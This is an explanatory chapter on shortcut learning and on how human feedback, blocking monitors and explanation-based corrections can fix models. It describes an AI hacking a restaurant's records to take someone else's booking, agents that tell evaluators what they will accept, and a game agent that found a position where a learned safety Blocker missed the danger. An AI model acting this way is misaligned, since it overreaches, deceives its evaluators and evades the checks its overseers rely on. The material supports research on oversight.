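Many errors are harder to spot than a cow on a beach labelled as a camel. Dragan imagines a user who asks an AI system to make a reservation at a full restaurant. The system hacks the restaurant's records and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. Training then rewards the hack, which the user would have rejected if they had known about it.

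A model can learn the wrong rule even if every judgement during training is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that honestly reports its beliefs with one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would accept. If the evaluations are correct throughout training, both agents can earn the highest reward. The paper proves that no feedback strategy based only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent. The theorem does not imply that honesty is unlikely or rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings.

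The model may still memorise the exceptions and keep the shortcut, as Puli and colleagues' linear model did. A classifier can learn that one beach picture shows a cow and still label the next cow on a beach "camel". Reviewers can detect this by testing the classifier on distinguishing examples that were not in the training data.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) proposes adjusting a classifier's scores during training, using predictions from another model that did not train on the example. The method adds the logarithm of each predicted probability to the classifier's score for that class. If the other model gives the beach picture 0.9 for camel and 0.1 for cow, the classifier's own score for "cow" must exceed its score for "camel" by ln 9, about 2.2, just to make the two equally likely. On ordinary pictures, the added terms already favour the right answer,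 so the classifier gains little by learning the background. Without labels for the shortcut, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4 to 88.1 per cent on Waterbirds, but only from 67.2 to 68.1 per cent on CivilComments.

### The odds of a random check

Suppose a model follows a shortcut that disagrees with the intended solution on 0.1 per cent of inputs. The probability that n randomly chosen inputs include at least one distinguishing example is

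1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

For 1,000 inputs, this probability is about 63 per cent. In the other 37 per cent of cases, a reviewer would check all 1,000 answers and find no sign of the shortcut. Raising the probability to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 checks.

One example that distinguishes the two rules may not be enough, because the model can memorise it. Finding 50 would take about 50,000 random checks. Contractors comparing clips for Christiano and colleagues typically took three to five seconds per comparison. At four seconds per check, the reviewer would need about 56 hours, and would spend almost all of that time on inputs for which both rules give the same answer.

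The task is much easier if designers have two candidate rules. A computer can apply both to 100,000 unlabelled pictures and select the 100 or so on which they disagree. If one of the candidates is the intended solution, one correct label on any of those pictures identifies it. Reviewers make mistakes, but a few extra labels reduce the risk. If a reviewer is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three labels is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

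### Finding inputs on which rules disagree

A model's own uncertainty is sometimes enough to find useful inputs. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen et al., 2022) trained an image model on a small labelled set, requested labels for the pictures on which it was least confident, and repeated the process. On Waterbirds, the model selected many pictures in which the bird and background did not match. Average accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than with randomly chosen pictures, and the model needed a fifth as many labels to match the final accuracy of random selection.

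The method helped only with pretrained models; without pretraining, it made no difference or made results worse. One likely reason is that the pretrained networks already represented the type of bird and the background in ways that were easy to tell apart. A model that has learned only the background may be confident about every picture, including those it gets wrong.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead make a network learn more than one rule. Their method, DivDis, works as follows:

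1. Train a network with two heads, which are separate output layers on top of shared earlier layers. Both heads learn to fit the labelled data.
2. At the same time, apply both heads to unlabelled data from the conditions in which people will use the model, and penalise statistical dependence between their answers.
3. Rank the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree, and ask a person to label the top few.
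4. Keep the head that gets more of these right.

The penalty is the mutual information between the answers of the two heads,

I = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))],

where the sum covers every pair of answers a and b. Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background then agree on half the pictures, and I is zero. Two identical heads have an I of ln 2, or 0.69. So do two heads that always give opposite answers, which is why the method penalises dependence instead of simply rewarding disagreement. A head that reverses the background rule still uses the background.

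DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 per cent on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every labelled training picture. An ensemble of two independently trained networks reached 34.8 per cent. With four labels from the new conditions, DivDis did better than two other methods with 128. On the collages of digits and photographs, where networks usually rely on the digit because it is simpler, one label was enough to choose the better head.

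However, DivDis depends heavily on the unlabelled data. If the background matched the animal in 95 per cent of the unlabelled pictures, the mutual information between the animal rule and the background rule would be 0.49, so the penalty would push the heads away from that pair of rules. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that DivDis worked best when the shortcut was right on half of the unlabelled examples. D-BAT, a related method that rewards disagreement on every example, worked best when the shortcut was always wrong. Moving away from the best proportion lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

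Using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from training more than two heads. If neither head has learned the intended solution, the person can only choose the better of two wrong rules.

### One human choice in CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to the agent that runs past the coin. Two of the five researchers worked at the company Aligned AI, and the team used a proprietary method called ACE. They first trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward. ACE compared images from the two kinds of level and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

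A person could then look at one high-scoring image for each candidate and choose between them, which supplies one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen reward function instead of the true reward. Another agent, called "prudent", maximised the average of the two candidates and needed no human choice. The table gives the share of 50,000 test levels in which each agent got the coin.

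| Agent | Levels with coin collected (%) |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.50 |
| Standard agent | 59.13 |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42 |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70 |

The standard agent did only slightly better than the simple rule, so it probably got most of its coins by accident. About half of ACE's improvement over the standard agent came from the human choice. The comparison is not entirely even, because only the ACE agents had extra training on levels with moved coins. The best agent failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the scores do not show whether it failed to seek the coin or failed to survive the obstacles. Finding the right pair of candidates is the hardest part of the problem, and other researchers cannot easily check how the algorithm did this because it is proprietary.

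### Asking a mentor

An agent could also ask for help when it encounters something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, stood in for a human supervisor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, this mentor chose the first agent's next action. The mentor's help did not retrain the agent, so it could improve the outcome without correcting the agent's proxy goal.

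Help always improved performance. But when the agent asked for it because it was uncertain about its next action, it usually asked too late, after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when it passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of those requests came before the agent had passed the coin. Asking when an observation was unusual worked about as well as asking at random.

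To find out why, the researchers trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. One used the raw image and asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used the first agent's internal representation of the image. It asked 6.1 per cent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin. Langosco and colleagues had similarly found that the coin made no discernible difference to their critic's estimates of future reward.

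An agent that has learned to ignore a cue cannot use its own uncertainty to detect that the cue has moved. ACE avoids this problem by comparing images directly, and DivDis by training a second rule that can give different answers from the first.

### Blocking the action

Some mistakes are too harmful to allow even once, so a person has to reject the action before it happens. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this in three Atari games, in which they defined certain outcomes as catastrophes. In Pong, for example, the agent's paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen. Their method works as follows:

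1. A person watches every step and replaces any catastrophic action with a safe one.
2. The agent receives a penalty for the action it tried to take.
3. The person's decisions become training data for a second network, the Blocker, which learns to imitate them.
4. Once the Blocker is reliable enough, it takes over from the person permanently.

After about four and a half hours of human oversight, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version failed because agents can earn more points in this game by dying at the right moment and repeating the level. After 16 million frames, the agent found a position at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in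 the training labels, and the retrained Blocker let through about a twentieth as many deaths.

Penalties without blocking did not eliminate catastrophes in any of the games, even after long training. In Pong, the cause seems to have been forgetting. After the agent mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3 as training continued. The agent no longer attempted any catastrophes once training was stopped and it was made to always choose its most probable action. A rejection can therefore change a model's behaviour and then lose its effect during later training.

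Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time required as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The agent soon learned to avoid most catastrophes, which raised ρ to about 100,000. If ρ had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous work. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimated at least a year.

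Robotics researchers still use human intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one method that gives the robot a negative reward when a person takes control, so the robot can learn from the intervention even if the person's correction is poor. In most such systems, an operator has to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and make the correction. *UniIntervene++* transfers these jobs to a second learning agent and keeps the person as a backup.

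### Can learned judges replace people?

One objection is that, with labour costs like these, people cannot supply nearly as many judgements as training needs. The usual reply is that a learned judge, such as a reward model or the Blocker, can extend a small number of human judgements to millions of new cases.

Christiano and colleagues provide strong evidence for this reply. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agents' interactions with their environments. With 700 human comparisons, agents on simulated robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. A simulated robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, and the computing about 25 dollars.

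But a learned judge adds no human information about cases that people never judged. If two rules disagree on 0.1 per cent of cases, 900 random judgements have about a 41 per cent chance of including none of them. The judge then relies on its inductive bias, which may favour the same shortcut. If it does, the judge can repeat the mistake throughout training.

The cases also change as the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to very long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent is learning.

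To use that feedback efficiently, they trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Disagreement is informative only if the models have learned different rules, but separately trained networks often learn the same shortcut, as the ensemble's poor result on Waterbirds suggests.

A language model could be a better judge because its pretraining data already contains a lot about what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes using feedback from a language model to counteract proxy goals. Dragan thinks asking models what people want is promising, but warns that their answers can depend on how the question is worded. In her example, when a model had to explain its answer, it rejected making people falsely believe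 they were happy, but it accepted this when asked only for a yes or no.

Dragan also recommends that a system stay uncertain about the reward instead of settling on one estimate. For example, if people have approved of a little persuasion, the system should not conclude that they would approve of a lot. This helps when the feedback fits several possible goals, but not when it is consistently wrong, as it would be if every user approved of the stolen restaurant reservation.

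## Correcting the reasons behind an answer

A reviewer who checks only answers will approve the label "cow" for a picture of a cow in a meadow, even if the classifier relied on the grass. If the reviewer can also see which part of the picture the classifier used, they can accept the answer but reject the reason. That feedback can help correct the shortcut, even though the cow and the grass both lead to the same answer in this picture.

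Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, call this explanatory interactive learning. It works as follows:

1. The system picks an example, often one on which the model is unsure.
2. The model predicts a label, and an explanation method estimates which parts of the input influenced the prediction.
3. A person checks both. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not matter. If both are right, the person does nothing.
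4. The system adds the correction to the training data, retrains the model and returns to step 1.

Three explanation methods are common in this work. Input gradients measure how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM makes a coarser heatmap from the last convolutional layer. LIME hides parts of the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

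### Randomising the marked region

One way to use a correction is to add copies of the example with the same label but random values in the marked region. Each copy is a new distinguishing example. This works with any kind of model.

Training a linear model to give two copies of an example the same score can stop it from using an irrelevant input. Suppose the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the copies differ only in the irrelevant input x₂. Their scores then differ by w₂ times the difference in x₂, so if training makes the scores equal, w₂ must be zero.

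Schramowski and colleagues tested this on small pictures of clothing with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the class in training but was random in the test. A network trained without corrections classified 48 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Adding one copy of every training picture with a random shade raised this to 82 per cent, and adding three copies raised it to 85 per cent. One copy has a large effect because it makes the shade random in half of the training data. If the random shade were one of ten equally likely values, predicting the class from the shade would be wrong for 45 per cent of the training pictures.

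The values used to replace the marked region matter. Schramowski and colleagues also suggest filling it with the same region from other examples of the same class. That would fail if every picture of a horse carried the same photographer's tag, because the tag would be replaced with an identical one.

### Penalising the marked region

The alternative is to leave the data alone and change the loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, minimise

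L = −Σ y_nk ln ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ ln ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ².

The first term is the ordinary log-loss over examples n and classes k, where ŷ_nk is the predicted probability and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The middle term, which is new, penalises the input gradient only at pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. A_nd is 1 if pixel d of example n is marked and 0 otherwise. The last term is the usual penalty on large parameters.

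In an example image of four pixels, the top left pixel is a marked cue with value 1, another pixel belongs to the object and also has value 1, and the remaining two are 0. A logistic regression gives the correct class a probability p = σ(s), where s is the weighted sum of the pixels. With two classes, the derivative in the middle term is (1 − 2p)w_d. The table compares two settings of the weights.

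| | Shortcut weights | Intended weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the corner | 3 | 0 |
| Weight on the object | 1 | 4 |
| Score s | 4 | 4 |
| Probability p | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Log-loss | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Penalty on the corner, before multiplying by λ₁ | 8.36 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 10 | 16 |

The log-loss does not distinguish between the two settings of the weights, and the penalty on large weights slightly favours the shortcut. With λ₁ at 0.1, the new term adds 0.84 to the loss of the shortcut setting and nothing to that of the other.

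Designers cannot choose λ₁ by validation accuracy if the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the first two terms of the loss are roughly equal. Missing that value by a factor of ten made little difference in their tests, but a much larger λ₁ outweighed the log-loss so heavily that the model's predictions were no better than guesses.

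They tested the loss on handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in training but not in the test. An ordinary network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in training but 55 per cent in the test. With the squares marked, its test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the same as that network's accuracy on digits without squares.

When nobody can mark the irrelevant pixels, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks, penalising each for using the pixels that had the largest gradients in the earlier ones. A person then chooses among the networks, much as with the two heads of DivDis. On the digits, the second network already recovered the lost accuracy.

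### The leaf and the agar

Schramowski and colleagues also applied the penalty to a real scientific problem. Their 2,410 images showed discs cut from healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet leaves and placed on agar, a nutrient jelly. One network used hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, including some beyond the visible range. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 99 per cent.

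Heatmaps showed that the network recognised infected samples by the agar, whose reflectance also differed between the two groups. A biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification. The researchers then marked everything outside the leaf in every image and retrained the network, applying the penalty at the last convolutional layer.

They had no test images without the shortcut, so they replaced the background of the existing images with a uniform value. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

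| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 95 |
| Background set to the average background | 81 | 87 |
| Background set to the average of whole images | 50 | 82 |

The first network fell to chance in the last test, while the corrected one stayed above chance but lost 13 points. The corrected network may still have relied partly on the agar, or the artificial backgrounds may have disturbed it in other ways.

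Correction worked less well on ordinary colour images. Accuracy fell only from 89 to 87 per cent, but no setting of the penalty eliminated the network's reliance on the background. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that a colour image does not contain. When the intended cue is faint, removing the shortcut lowers accuracy more, and the log-loss offsets more of the penalty's effect.

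### Six methods compared

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six ways of using such corrections. Four penalise the model for relying on the marked region, each using a different explanation method. A fifth, HINT, rewards the model when its heatmap covers the relevant region, and the sixth adds copies of the training images with the marked region randomised. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on images of digits and clothing with grey squares, and on photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain coloured patches.

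| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the squares | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Penalty, input gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Penalty, Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Penalty, influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Penalty, contextual decomposition | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| Reward (HINT) | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Randomised copies | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

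The original penalty on input gradients performed well compared with later methods. Rewarding a network for using the right region did not help on the clothing pictures, probably because the network can use the object and the square together.

Friedrich and colleagues also replaced the correct marks with arbitrary ones. This should remove the benefit, and for most methods it largely did. But the penalty based on contextual decomposition raised accuracy on the digits by 17.8 points with arbitrary marks and by 18.2 with correct ones, so hardly any of its gain came from the information in the marks. The penalties often worked nearly as well with incomplete marks as with complete ones. But randomised copies raised accuracy on the clothing by only 3.4 points with incomplete marks, compared with 29.4 with complete ones, because part of the square remained visible in every copy.

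No method improved average accuracy on the skin lesions, although most reduced the heatmap intensity on the patches. Average accuracy may be the wrong measure for this task, since a later study found gains in accuracy on the worst-performing group.

### A gap in the penalty

The input gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. Suppose the corner of an image is always 0 for one class and 1 for the other, and a network computes

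h(x) = max(0, x − 0.3) − max(0, x − 0.7).

The function h is flat below 0.3 and above 0.7 and rises in between. Its gradient is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero on every training image. But h is 0 for one class and 0.4 for the other, so the network can still use it to separate them.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, point out that penalties on explanations need strong smoothing to work, which harms performance. They instead vary the marked region and train the model to keep its output stable. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, combine this idea with the gradient penalty. Their loss is

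ℓ(f(x), y) + λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖,

where m marks the irrelevant pixels, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the maximum covers every change ξ up to a size ε. In the example, an ε of 0.4 would reach the slope of h and penalise it.

Finding the exact maximum gradient is too slow, so the researchers tried three approximations. The first samples random changes to the input and takes the largest gradient found. The second follows gradients to search for a change that produces a large one. The third calculates a range that must contain every possible gradient. This range overestimates the maximum, but if the estimate is still small, changes of up to ε in the marked region are guaranteed to hardly affect the output.

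The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Each film review has a misleading name added to its text. A dash means the study did not report that combination.

| Method | Digits | Skin, added patch | Film reviews | Skin, real patches | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
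| Heo and colleagues, with that penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | – | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Robust, random sampling | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Robust, gradient search | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Robust, guaranteed bound | 94.7 | 78.1 | – | 71.5 | 82.3 |

The guaranteed bound did best on three of the four image datasets. On the digit images, its advantage was several times the variation between runs, but other comparisons are less certain. For example, random sampling on the leaf images had a standard deviation of 29 points. The bound is the hardest version to scale, and the study used only the other two versions on the larger pretrained networks.

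Ghitu and colleagues then degraded the annotations. On the digits, models trained with the guaranteed bound kept almost all their worst-group accuracy until no marks were left, whereas models trained with the older methods lost accuracy quickly. Shrinking the marks did little harm, moving them did more, and enlarging them did the most. Enlarged marks cover part of the object, so training suppresses the intended cue, and a few careful marks are therefore better than many loose ones.

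Much of the earlier methods' success may come from weight decay. In an appendix, the researchers report that when they kept weight decay at its usual strength, the methods that used it scored about the same however many images had marks. The guaranteed bound did not use weight decay in the test with missing marks.

### Models with named concepts

Heatmaps are an attempt to explain a model after training. A concept bottleneck model has a place for corrections in its architecture. As Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe it, one network g turns the input into a short list of named concepts, and a second network f computes the label from that list alone:

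ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. Suppose f is 0.5 + 1.5 × spur + 1.0 × narrowing, and g gives 0.9 for the spur and 0.2 for the narrowing. The predicted severity is then 2.05. If a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the 0.9 to 0, which lowers the predicted severity to 0.7.

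Overwriting a value corrects one answer but leaves the parameters unchanged, so g may make the same mistake on the next X-ray. The corrected value can also serve as an ordinary training label for g.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two networks. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, g is trained first and f then learns from its predictions. Joint training adjusts both networks together to minimise the label loss plus λ times the concept losses. On knee X-rays with ten concepts, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, the joint model misclassified 19.9 per cent, compared with about 24 per cent for the independent and sequential models and 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. Correcting some of the concepts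 at test time improved accuracy substantially.

The bottleneck keeps the background away from f, but g still receives the whole image. If birds with webbed feet usually appear on water, g can learn to predict webbed feet from the water. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model with such a shortcut can score well on concepts if the validation data have the same skew.

### Leakage

A concept value can also carry information that its name does not suggest. Suppose two equally common species both have grey wings, and g outputs 0.9 for "grey wings" on one and 0.8 on the other. Both values round to yes, so the concept is always correct. But f can use the difference to tell the species apart, and that difference might come from the background.

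Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task by the condition

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

where I is mutual information, Cᵢ the true concept, Ĉᵢ its predicted value and Y the label. In the example, the true concept gives no information about the species, so the right side is zero. The predicted value identifies the species completely, so the left side is ln 2, or 0.69.

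*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help it predict "male". This leakage does not lower accuracy, so ordinary tests miss it. One check is to give the label predictor only concepts known to be irrelevant to the label and see whether it still predicts the label well.

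Joint training encourages leakage because g can lower the label loss by encoding hidden information in its concept predictions. Independent training does not, because f learns only from the true concept values. Some of the joint model's advantage on birds may therefore come from leakage.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before f receives it reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). Mistakes by g can let leakage persist. For example, if g wrongly gives "no" for grey wings mainly on one species, the rounded value still helps to identify that species.

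A flawed model can still have a low leakage score. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage about the task in four concept architectures. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored about 0.1. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so overwriting a concept in such a model may not change the prediction.

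Some leakage may be worth keeping. If two species share every attribute on the list, a strict bottleneck cannot tell them apart. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that forcing a model to use only its listed concepts can greatly reduce its accuracy. However, a leakage score does not show whether the leaked information is a real difference in the beak that nobody listed or the background of the image.

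### Does the explanation match the model?

Correcting a heatmap helps only if the heatmap reflects what the model uses. Ross and colleagues found some evidence that input gradients do reflect this. They combined measurements of flowers and tumours in one dataset, so that either set could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent, which shows that the network relied on them. Input gradients revealed this reliance, but LIME identified only one important measurement, which came from the tumours.

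Friedrich and colleagues found similar disagreements. On the digits, a Grad-CAM heatmap of the uncorrected network did not highlight the square, although test accuracy showed that the network relied on it. Each correction method also scored best when judged by the explanation method it used. After training with a penalty on input gradients, the average activation in the square was 0 per cent when measured by input gradients, 13 per cent by Grad-CAM and 32 per cent by LIME. Accuracy had fully recovered with this penalty, so LIME probably overstated the network's remaining reliance on the square.

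Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others to rely on none of these cues. Post hoc explanations could confirm that a model relied on a visible cue the researchers already had in mind, but they were less effective for blur. Heatmaps could also highlight a cue in models that did not use it, so a bright patch over a tag is not enough to show that a model relies on the tag.

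Adebayo and colleagues used a more direct test that needs no heatmap. They added the suspected cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes, and counted how often its answer changed to the class associated with the cue. If this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, they treated the model as relying on the cue. The test only works for cues that somebody already suspects.

### Do people notice a wrong reason?

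People seem to notice when a model's reasons are wrong if they know the right one. Schramowski and colleagues told 106 people the correct rule for classifying small black-and-white images, then showed them a simulated model whose accuracy rose to 100 per cent. Participants' trust that the model had learned the rule rose with its accuracy when they saw no explanations or when the explanations came to match the rule, but did not rise significantly when the explanations came to match a wrong rule.

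People are also fairly good at supplying corrections. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, asked 713 people to check a box that supposedly showed where a model had found a face, and to move it if it was misplaced. They had six seconds per image. On average, their boxes covered 76 to 78 per cent of the true area. The figure was 69 per cent when the model's box was wrong, and between 62 and 66 per cent on the most difficult images. The order in which people saw good and bad explanations made little difference. The images were heavily blurred, so people might do better on clear ones. But their errors resemble the shifted marks that harmed training in the tests by Ghitu and colleagues.

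Finding a shortcut that nobody has mentioned is much harder. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanation methods helped them detect a faulty model unless they had been warned about possible shortcuts. Even then, only a method that tests for named concepts helped, and only when the shortcut was a visible cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this negative result is, arguing from a different measure that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

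The choice of examples can also mislead people. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, describe a classifier that has found a few of 25 clusters of red points and confidently labels the other clusters blue. If the system asks only about examples the classifier is unsure of, it keeps choosing points near the known clusters. The person sees better and better answers with sensible explanations, but never sees the missing clusters. Popordanoska and colleagues propose showing a summary of the whole model and letting the person choose the examples, although they tested this only with simulated users on artificial data.

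### The cost of marking

Marking images can take little work when the shortcut is simple. In an artificial task with two valid rules, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5 per cent of the data, to switch a network from one rule to the other. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 were enough, which would take five minutes to mark at six seconds each. Friedrich and colleagues found that the penalty on input gradients needed only a few dozen marked images, while randomised copies needed many more. For the leaf images, a biologist made a single decision for the whole dataset, because the background was always irrelevant.

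These cases are favourable because the same kind of mark applied to every image. A dataset with many different shortcuts would need marks for each, and medical images need expert annotators. There is some evidence that people are willing to do the work. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which people readily gave a lot of feedback when they could write it freely.

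Labelling concepts takes more work than labelling classes alone. Labelling 112 attributes on each of the 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million judgements. Koh and colleagues assigned the same attributes to every bird of a species, which leaves 22,400 separate values, 112 for each of 200 species. This method doesn't work for X-rays, because two patients with the same grade of arthritis can have different symptoms.

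### When the cue and the object share pixels

Marking part of an image can single out a cue only if the cue has its own location. If a network recognises a digit by its colour, the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, so an annotator can only exclude both or allow both. A hospital's colour cast or a scanner's style covers the whole image, so it cannot be marked separately either. Friedrich and colleagues deliberately used only cues that could be separated by location.

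In such cases, a person has to name the cue instead of pointing to it. Designers can then randomise the cue by making copies with the digit in random colours. They can also use a bottleneck with separate concepts for colour and shape and withhold the colour from f, although information about colour could still leak through the shape concept. Friedrich and colleagues mention feedback given as statements, such as an instruction never to base a decision on an object's shape. A system that accepts such feedback still has to connect the words to something it can measure in the model.

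Heatmaps may still help with such cues, since Delzer and Bender's comparison, which usually favoured methods based on explanations, included a hospital's colour cast.

### What counts as a reason in a language model?

In text, the nearest equivalent of marking pixels is marking words. For the film reviews, Ghitu and colleagues added "spielberg" to every positive training review and "jonah" to every negative one, then assigned the names at random in the test. An ordinarily trained BERT model predicted sentiment from the name in almost every case, which explains its worst-group accuracy of 0.1 per cent. Penalising the gradient at the misleading words raised that accuracy to as much as 83 per cent.

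That works because the added names never affect the sentiment, but most words matter in some sentences and not in others. "Not amazing" is negative because of how the two words relate, so marking either as irrelevant would be a mistake. Schramowski and colleagues also found right and wrong reasons harder to define for language than for images.

People can instead write out their reasons and use them as training data, with mixed results. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) notes that on some tasks, thousands of written explanations brought no clear improvement. Even when explanations help, the model may not have used the reasons in them. In *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023), models learned to identify how two things named in a sentence are related. Randomly corrupted explanations helped about as much as real ones,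 apparently because the extra text gave the model more context to adjust during training.

*Tell me why!* (2021) trained agents on tasks such as finding the odd one out among several objects, and found that the content of the explanations mattered. Explanations that responded to what agents had just done helped most, and in the harder tasks agents learned only with this kind. Explanations unrelated to the situation did not help.

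Current language models can also write out their reasoning, which a person could read and correct. But this text is another output of the model, and it may omit the cue that determined the answer. Penalising what the text contains can then hide a shortcut without removing it. Changing the suspected cue while keeping everything else the same gives more reliable evidence. If a model's reasoning about an essay discusses only the argument, but changing only the student's name changes the grade, then the name was one of the reasons for the grade.

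## When suppressing one shortcut produces another

Shortcut substitution is an increase in a model's reliance on one shortcut after designers have suppressed another. A classifier that can no longer identify cows by the grass behind them might use a fence instead. Most remedies target a known cue, but training still favours any other cue that helps predict the label. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that the usual tests miss this. These tests check whether a model avoids a known shortcut, not whether it has learned anything relevant to the task.

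Gradient starvation makes substitution likely. If a dominant cue has been depriving a weaker one of training signal, removing the dominant cue restores that signal, even if the weaker cue is also a shortcut. This happened when Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of their images and the models relied on size instead.

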